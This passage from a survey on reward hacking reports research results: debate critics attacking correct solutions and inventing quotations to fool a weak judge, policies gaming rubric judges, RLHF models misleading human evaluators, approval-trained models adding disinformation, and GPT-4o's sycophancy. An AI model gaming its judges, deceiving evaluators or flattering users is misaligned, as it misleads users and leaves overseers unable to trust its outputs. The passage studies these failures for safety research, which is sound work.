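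(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of it. This percentage is less certain than the gain itself. The top figure comes from one training run, and if its true value were at the lower end of the 95% interval, 75.85%, the same 2.11 points would amount to about 66% of the gap. The other figures pool three single-solution runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

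They consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they may keep training a policy that is getting worse.

In the debate runs, the solver still took shortcuts but did not impersonate the judge. The critic often found genuine gaps in the solutions. In one problem, the solver minimised an expression by requiring the derivative of a cubic to have real roots, and the critic replied that the cubic itself did not have the three positive roots the problem needed. The judge then rejected the solution. At other times the critic quibbled over wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got more reward for attacking correct solutions.

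A further experiment suggests why gaming appears so easily. When the policy was trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and held-out rewards widened much more with rewards based on true answers than with rewards from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for fooling the judge work on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the policy could learn these tricks from even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool, then use them on all the others.

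### Limiting the critic

In early experiments without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe the longer argument. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed, as the last row of the acceptance-rate table suggests it would. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver must prepare for every possible attack.

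The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. The prompt stated the word limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to the number of words over it. This restored the balance, and all three limits gave similar peak accuracies.

The penalty works well partly because a program can count words exactly. In the earlier model of fines, this means a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms, so the critic can't hide a long critique. But the critic can still switch to tactics the penalty doesn't cover. With 150 words, it used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy held up.

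The drawback is that a short critique may not explain a subtle error well enough, so the judge may accept a flawed solution that a longer explanation would have exposed. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

A critic that can recognise an error may still fail to persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the true answers, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It improved much more slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy, or that the judge may stick to its initial verdict.

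To test an even weaker judge, the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Early tests with the stronger judge found no benefit from a reply.

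### When the critic fools the judge

A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, also trained solvers and critics on math problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh and unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with two rounds of criticism, the critic agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn.

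The solver's accuracy can improve even as the judge's verdicts get worse. If the judge accepts 40% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but the solver's expected reward is still 0.35 higher when it is right. That difference is larger than in the example without a critic.

The two studies also differ in their setups. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which Kenton and colleagues regard as an artificial handicap. DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models. It also found that critics exploit the judge when nothing restrains them, so the studies disagree mainly about whether that danger can be contained.

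*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), studied when debate helps without any training. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The weakened judge in DeepMind's experiment often failed to check claims.

### Scoring against written criteria

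Developers can also help a weak judge by giving it smaller questions through a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge considers satisfied. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge decides that an answer meets the first and last, the answer earns 0.7. Developers use rubrics for medical advice, scientific explanations and other tasks without a single right answer.

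Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves out something important. To study the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, a panel of three more capable models unanimously rejected.

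| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, well over half of the apparent new progress was eventually false by the panel's standard. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy lost a quarter of its gain after step 200. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, and confused a related topic with the specific point required.

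The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of work that does not affect pay. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would fix the problem, and their panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots with the judges.

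In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to game by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored every answer in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons within the group stayed fair. A standard template that satisfies the criterion "well organised" earns credit for it only at steps where that criterion is in use.

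The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a stronger check. In science, the stronger judge's score for an ordinary run fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were ignored. Peak scores were similar, so ignoring criteria mainly slowed the decline. On medical prompts, ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using them all.

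Yang, Guo and colleagues offer an intuition for the improvement, but its cause is not established. Averaged over many random selections, the method shrinks every answer's advantage by the same factor, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that factor. The remaining effect is added noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because a template can still earn credit from the copy that remains. If two criteria cover the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing them as a pair raises this to 50%, and it improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects.

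### Changing only what should not matter

A detector of gaming is hard to evaluate if nobody knows when the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added known biases to a rubric judge, giving answers a bonus of 0.5 for features such as particular words or self-praise. Gaming appeared in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier when the feature was already common in good answers, presumably because training reinforced both together.

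An AI agent then received the training logs without being told about the bias. The best version of the agent compared early and late answers and located the start of gaming to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed it in three of the six runs.

The Evaluator Stress Test needs no training history for its basic comparison. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite an answer in two ways. One set of rewrites changes only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and the other changes the content while keeping the format. If F and C are the average drops in the judge's score under the two kinds of change, the test calculates

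G = F / (F + C + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on format. In the paper's example of a good summary, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so G is about 0.35. In its example of gaming, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, because the judge liked the changed content better. G is then about 1.6, although the paper says that it lies between 0 and 1. The warning is still clear, but the number is no longer a share.

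The same idea applies outside language tasks. If a simulated robot loses its high reward after a slight change in the physics, it was probably exploiting a fault in the simulator.

Akter and colleagues combined the test with two other detectors and checked the results against human labels for 1,200 language-model outputs. The combined system caught about 79% of all gaming, and about 74% of the outputs it flagged were gaming. During training on summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The detectors typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

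Software checks whether each format rewrite has kept the original meaning, and about 6% fail. In those cases, the false alarm rate rises from 6.2% to 18.3%, although extra checks bring it down to 4.2%. A policy can also learn to evade the test. When an attacker knew how the test worked, the share of correct alarms fell to about 66%.

The tester also has to change the right feature. For DeepMind's single-solution runs, deleting the invented remarks and asking the judge again would be a more useful test than turning paragraphs into bullet points, which would not expose the remarks because it would leave them in place.

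## Training and selecting models by what people prefer

Like the language-model judges in the previous section, people accept wrong answers that look right. Developers can train a model on people's choices, which makes whatever people preferred more common in its answers, or they can build several models and release the one people liked best. Only training can produce behaviour that no earlier version showed, because selection is limited to models the developers have already built.

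### Wrong answers that people accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided early evidence from human evaluators. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each.

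Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to imitate human judgement. For the questions, it came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For the programs, the policy earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

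Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which outputs came from the trained models.

| Training reward | Rise in outputs judged correct | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
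|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing between the two answers.

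The third column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different problems. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the increase doesn't come from reduced effort either.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their study doesn't show how many errors people would have caught with an hour for each answer.

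### Models trained to win an audience

Wen and colleagues used human approval as a stand-in for correctness, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made approval itself the goal. They trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the article.

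Each task had 1,024 training items. For each one, the model wrote two competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou used the results in two ways:

- Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The losing message is thrown away.
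- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member said about the two messages.

Both methods use a rank-based signal. A message that won by 11 votes to 9 counted as much as one that won by 20 to 0, and the reward did not penalise false claims.

El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the original ones on new items, before the same kind of audience. GPT-4o checked the messages for several faults. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of choices minus 50%, in percentage points.

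| Task and fault | Model | Gain | Messages with the fault, original model | Messages with the fault, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
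| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

"Disinformation" here means only a number or quantitative claim that GPT-4o flagged as absent from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post said 80.

The other two faults, populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts, became more common in both models. The share of Qwen's campaign statements that used populist language rose from 26.7% before training to about 30% afterwards. Of the ten combinations of model and fault, only Llama's disinformation on social media declined. Rejection fine-tuning produced slightly smaller gains on average and a similar overall increase in faults.

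The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by combining results from different training runs. It reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the vote gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, and the disinformation increase comes from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. The abstract's sales figures also mix the two training methods. The social media figures come from a single model, Qwen trained with text feedback. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of its posts, which the abstract reports as a 188.6% increase.

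### How much the false claims helped

These figures also limit how much of the success could have come from false claims. Training with text feedback added misrepresentation to about 0.3% of Llama's sales pitches. Even if every extra misrepresentation had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. By the same reasoning, extra disinformation could explain at most about 3.1 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media.

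This estimate depends on GPT-4o having found most of the faults. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches and 18 of 20 social media posts checked for disinformation, though samples this small leave room for error. Most of the gain probably came from changes GPT-4o did not flag, such as more appealing wording. So training for approval usually increased false claims, but the results don't show that false claims were the main source of the gain.

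### Simulated and real audiences

GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience using short character descriptions from a dataset that includes fictional people, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. This makes the audience a poor sample of shoppers and voters.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. The gains in approval therefore seem more robust than the increases in particular faults.

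Thirty-eight people also compared Llama's sales pitches for 49 products. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

The participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, without receiving the products or learning whether the descriptions were accurate. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the problem. The simulated customers could not give feedback such as returning a watch strap because it wasn't silicone.

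### Training on a search ranker's feedback

Publishers also compete for attention through search engines, which rank the pages people see. In *RLRF* (reinforcement learning from ranker feedback), Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to edit short documents to make them rank higher for a given query. The models received only the order of the documents, not the ranker's scores.

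The researchers collected training data in two ways. In the static version, a model edited a document five times and the ranker ordered the results. In the dynamic version, five copies of the model competed for 30 rounds on each of 450 queries, and each copy revised its document after receiving the latest ranking. In both versions, the researchers paired the highest-ranked document with the lowest-ranked one. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which made the higher-ranked document more probable relative to the lower-ranked one.

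In the main test, a trained agent competed against four untrained agents built on other language models, using 50 new queries. The agents could not edit each other's documents, so sabotage was not possible. An agent would come first in 20% of rounds by chance. The best trained agent, built on a Mistral model, came first in 60%, and its strongest rival in 11%. The same Mistral model trained on static data came first in only 29%. Mordo and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn both what ranks highly and how to respond to its rivals. Training did not always help, as an agent built on Llama only tied with its best rival, at 24%.

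A publisher may not know which ranker a search engine uses, and the engine can switch rankers. The researchers therefore also tested their Mistral agents with rankers that had not supplied the training feedback.

| Ranker in training | Ranker in the test | Trained agent came first | Best untrained agent came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, unsupervised | The same | 60% | 11% |
| E5, unsupervised | E5, supervised | 27% | 20% |
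| E5, unsupervised | Contriever | 28% | 25% |
| E5, unsupervised | Okapi BM25 | 29% | 21% |
| Contriever | E5, supervised | 44% | 17% |
| Contriever | E5, unsupervised | 50% | 15% |
| Contriever | Okapi BM25 | 58% | 12% |

E5 and Contriever compare a query and a document by meaning, while Okapi BM25 relies on the words they share. The agent trained with E5 was 40 points above chance when ranked by E5, but only 7 to 9 points above chance with the other rankers. Most of its advantage was therefore specific to E5, and under Contriever its lead over the best rival was not statistically significant. The agent trained with Contriever did much better on rankers it hadn't trained with. Mordo and colleagues suggest that some rankers provide training signals that generalise better than others, but they don't identify why.

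Success with a new ranker could mean that the documents improved, or that both rankers share a weakness. Two other measurements favour the first explanation. In most rounds, the original document supported a larger share of the trained agent's sentences than of the untrained agents'. The trained agent's documents also received higher relevance ratings in the first round, although this lead shrank by round 30 as the other agents caught up.

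### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

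To see how adding a useful signal can have this effect, suppose the total reward is p + wu, where p is the main reward, u is the user rating and w is the rating's weight.

| Reply | Main reward p | User rating u | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| Agreeable | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.33 |

The frank reply scores higher while w is below 0.6, and above that, training favours the agreeable one. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply the policy learns to favour, even if the main reward still scores the frank reply higher. Each reply in this example is rated separately, as with a thumbs-up, so the reversal doesn't depend on ranking.

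OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published neither the weights nor any measurements of sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

People's preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how they used the model. The results were good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

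The user trial was a poor check on this reward because it had the same bias. If people give higher ratings to agreeable replies, a model trained on those ratings will also tend to do well in a trial that counts them, so the result can't show whether the model has become more helpful or just more agreeable.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if user trials looked good.

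### Choosing among finished models

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models by its visitors' votes. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On this scale, a model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their contests, excluding ties.

Companies can train models to win users' votes on comparison sites such as LMArena. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced on Willison's blog, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site.

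*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could improve its ranking without training on votes. It could test several unreleased variants on the site under anonymous labels, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than models from some larger companies.

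The highest of several scores usually reflects both skill and luck. For example, a company's variants might differ in their true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, while the limited number of votes adds random error with the same standard deviation. If both follow normal distributions, the variant with the highest score has these average leads over a typical variant:

| Variants tested | Lead in the measured score | Lead in the true score |
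|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 32 | 16 |

Half of the measured lead is luck, as was half of the gain in the case where a reward model's errors varied as much as the true quality of the responses. New votes after the release would remove that half. The company would keep the other half as an advantage over a rival that had equally good variants but tested only one.

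Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Two pairs are too few to estimate the average benefit of private testing, but they show how much a model's rank can depend on which score its developer keeps.

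### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these claims. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are no evidence of a real difference. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that tested both copies could still publish whichever score happened to be higher.

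LMArena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, but their paper gives two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. The table above has the same limitation. LMArena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

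The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena said it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. A large company can also afford to build more variants, even if every developer has the same right to test them.

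In an earlier reply, LMArena said it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison objected that this avoided the main issue, which was that companies could pick the best of dozens of scores and hide the rest.

New votes remove the luck from a model's score, but what the score measures is still disputed. Private testing identifies the variant that wins the most votes. LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. But if visitors tend to prefer flattering replies, private testing will help a company find its most flattering variant, and that variant will also do well in the new votes.

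Testing many variants also gives a company more training data, because it receives the prompts that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the experiment does not show how much a model would gain on the site itself, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge. Still, a company that uses each round of tests to build its next variants is in effect training on the votes, though more slowly than if it trained on them directly.

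The site, now called Arena, still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately, according to its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. If a developer releases one of the variants, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for lucky scores, but the other variants' scores remain unpublished.

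Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would show how many variants a company tested to reach a high rank. A limit would reduce the lasting advantage if companies couldn't get around it by testing one batch after another. In the example above, a company that tested three variants in total would have a true lead of about 6 points, compared with 14 for one that tested 27.

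## Narrowed effort in training for mathematical reasoning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program determines the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known solution, so flattery doesn't help. Developers widely use this method for mathematics and code. It usually makes a model more likely to succeed on the first attempt. But several studies found that the trained model solves fewer problems than the original when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem, apparently because training concentrates its answers on a few approaches.

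A loss of variety hardly matters to someone who reads a single answer. But a mathematician with an automatic proof checker can generate hundreds of proofs and keep any that pass, so less variety can mean fewer proved theorems. Variety does not raise the reward, just as readable code did not raise the bonus in the multitask model.

### Success within k attempts

Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

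pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers don't know p, and making only k attempts gives a noisy estimate. The usual method is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. For example, if 3 of 10 attempts are correct and k is 2, then 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct answer, and the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

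Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and training changes this to 90% for one problem and 0% for the other.

| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 51% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward equals pass@1. Training has therefore raised the average reward by half, even though the model can no longer solve one of the two problems.

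### Original models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

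In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. After training, a model solved more Minerva problems nearly every time, but it also failed more of them on every attempt.

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a full set of software tests is hard to pass by luck.

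They conclude that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. As further evidence, they showed that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@k across the whole range of k.

Less random output explains only part of the loss. The researchers raised the trained model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly but did not close the gap.

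### GRPO neglects rare proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked for the cause in formal theorem proving, where the Lean proof checker accepts only complete, valid proofs and lucky guesses get no reward. The researchers used GRPO to train a DeepSeek theorem-proving model on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. The trained model was more likely than the original to prove a theorem when allowed up to 16 attempts, but less likely when allowed many more.

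He and colleagues then sorted the correct proofs for each theorem by how likely the model was to produce them before training. Training had often raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. They call this rank bias, where proofs are ranked by probability, not quality.

Rare proofs matter most when there are many attempts. For example, training might raise the chance of proving a theorem by a fifth:

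- If the chance was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already almost 100%.
- If the chance was 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

GRPO's formula gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage, so the formula itself doesn't favour probable proofs. He et al. suspect that the bias towards them comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns advantages into changes in the model's weights, but they don't identify the exact mechanism.

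### A bonus for unlikely proofs

Their remedy is to pay less for correct proofs that were already probable. They rank the G attempts at a theorem by probability, counting from 0 for the most probable, and set the reward to

R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G),

where R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. An invalid proof earns nothing, however unusual it is. In a group of four, where only the most and least probable attempts are valid, the rewards would be as follows.

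| | Most probable, valid | Second, invalid | Third, invalid | Least probable, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Advantage, without GRPO's division | +0.33 | −0.42 | −0.42 | +0.52 |

Under ordinary GRPO, both valid proofs would have an advantage of +0.5.

An update can make a valid proof less likely, although He and colleagues say that validity still determines the direction of each update. They leave out groups whose attempts are all valid or all invalid, but if 31 of 32 proofs are valid and the least probable one fails, the average reward is 0.84. The most probable valid proof earns only 0.75, so the update makes it less likely. This may help explain why the variety of proofs fell early in their best run but later recovered, while it fell steadily in the other runs.

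In one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, the original model proved 7,707, ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and the best run with the bonus proved 8,065. That run also had a stronger KL penalty and made two updates per batch of proofs instead of one. With those two changes but no bonus, the model proved 8,008, so the bonus added only 57. With a single update per batch, the bonus run proved 8,023.

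Extra updates help rare proofs because GRPO limits how far each batch can raise a proof's probability. Once the likely proofs reach the limit, the remaining updates act on the others. However, each extra update takes as long as the first.

The bonus slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. In a larger experiment, the model proved 88.8% of held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained version. On miniF2F, a public benchmark, it scored 50.6% and DeepSeek's version scored 51.2%. The reported margins of error are up to 0.9 points in the first comparison and 0.5 in the second, so neither difference is conclusive.

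In experiments by He and colleagues, strengthening the KL penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but did not improve much on the original model. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty, however, pass@128 became much lower. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because Yue and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001 rather than 0.1, as well as a different model and task.

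### Pushing right answers up and wrong answers down

Ordinary training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects by training one policy only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones.

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It gives every possible next token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After the policy has written an answer, the update changes the raw scores at each position in proportion to

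chosen token: s(1 − p)

any other token v: −s × p_v

Here p is the probability of the token the policy chose, p_v is the probability of the other token, and s is +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. In this example, the policy chose A, and the raw scores change by exactly these amounts.

| Token | Probability before | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 50% | 67% | 32% |
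| B | 30% | 18% | 43% |
| C | 15% | 11% | 19% |
| D | 5% | 4% | 6% |

Suppose a model chooses option A and reaches a right answer. The update makes every alternative less likely, even if option B would have led to another correct solution, and repeating it concentrates the probability on A. If A leads to a wrong answer, the update makes all the alternatives more likely, and those that already had a higher probability gain the most. An option D that the model rated as unlikely, perhaps because it is nonsense, stays unlikely.

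The factor 1 − p also makes the change small when the model is nearly certain of a token, so penalising a wrong solution does little damage to the grammar and notation it shares with correct ones. Training on wrong answers stops once the policy no longer makes mistakes on a problem, while training on right answers continues to sharpen the policy.

Researchers track this spread with entropy, which is high when many tokens have a reasonable chance and low when one dominates. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, training only on right answers lowers entropy and training only on wrong answers raises it.

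The effect of a single update also depends on how likely the token was. In the example above, penalising D would mostly raise the probability of A. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that heavier penalties on improbable tokens lowered entropy, while larger rewards for improbable tokens in correct answers raised it. The finding about rewards is consistent with He and colleagues' bonus for unlikely proofs.

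### What one-sided training achieved

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight attempts at each. For testing, they sampled 256 attempts from the model at each problem. In their weighted version of the training, the model learns from both right and wrong answers, but right answers count a tenth as much as wrong ones.

| Test and k | Base model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | GRPO | Weighted |
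|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 | 63.2% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| MATH, 256 | 96.9% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 96.7% |
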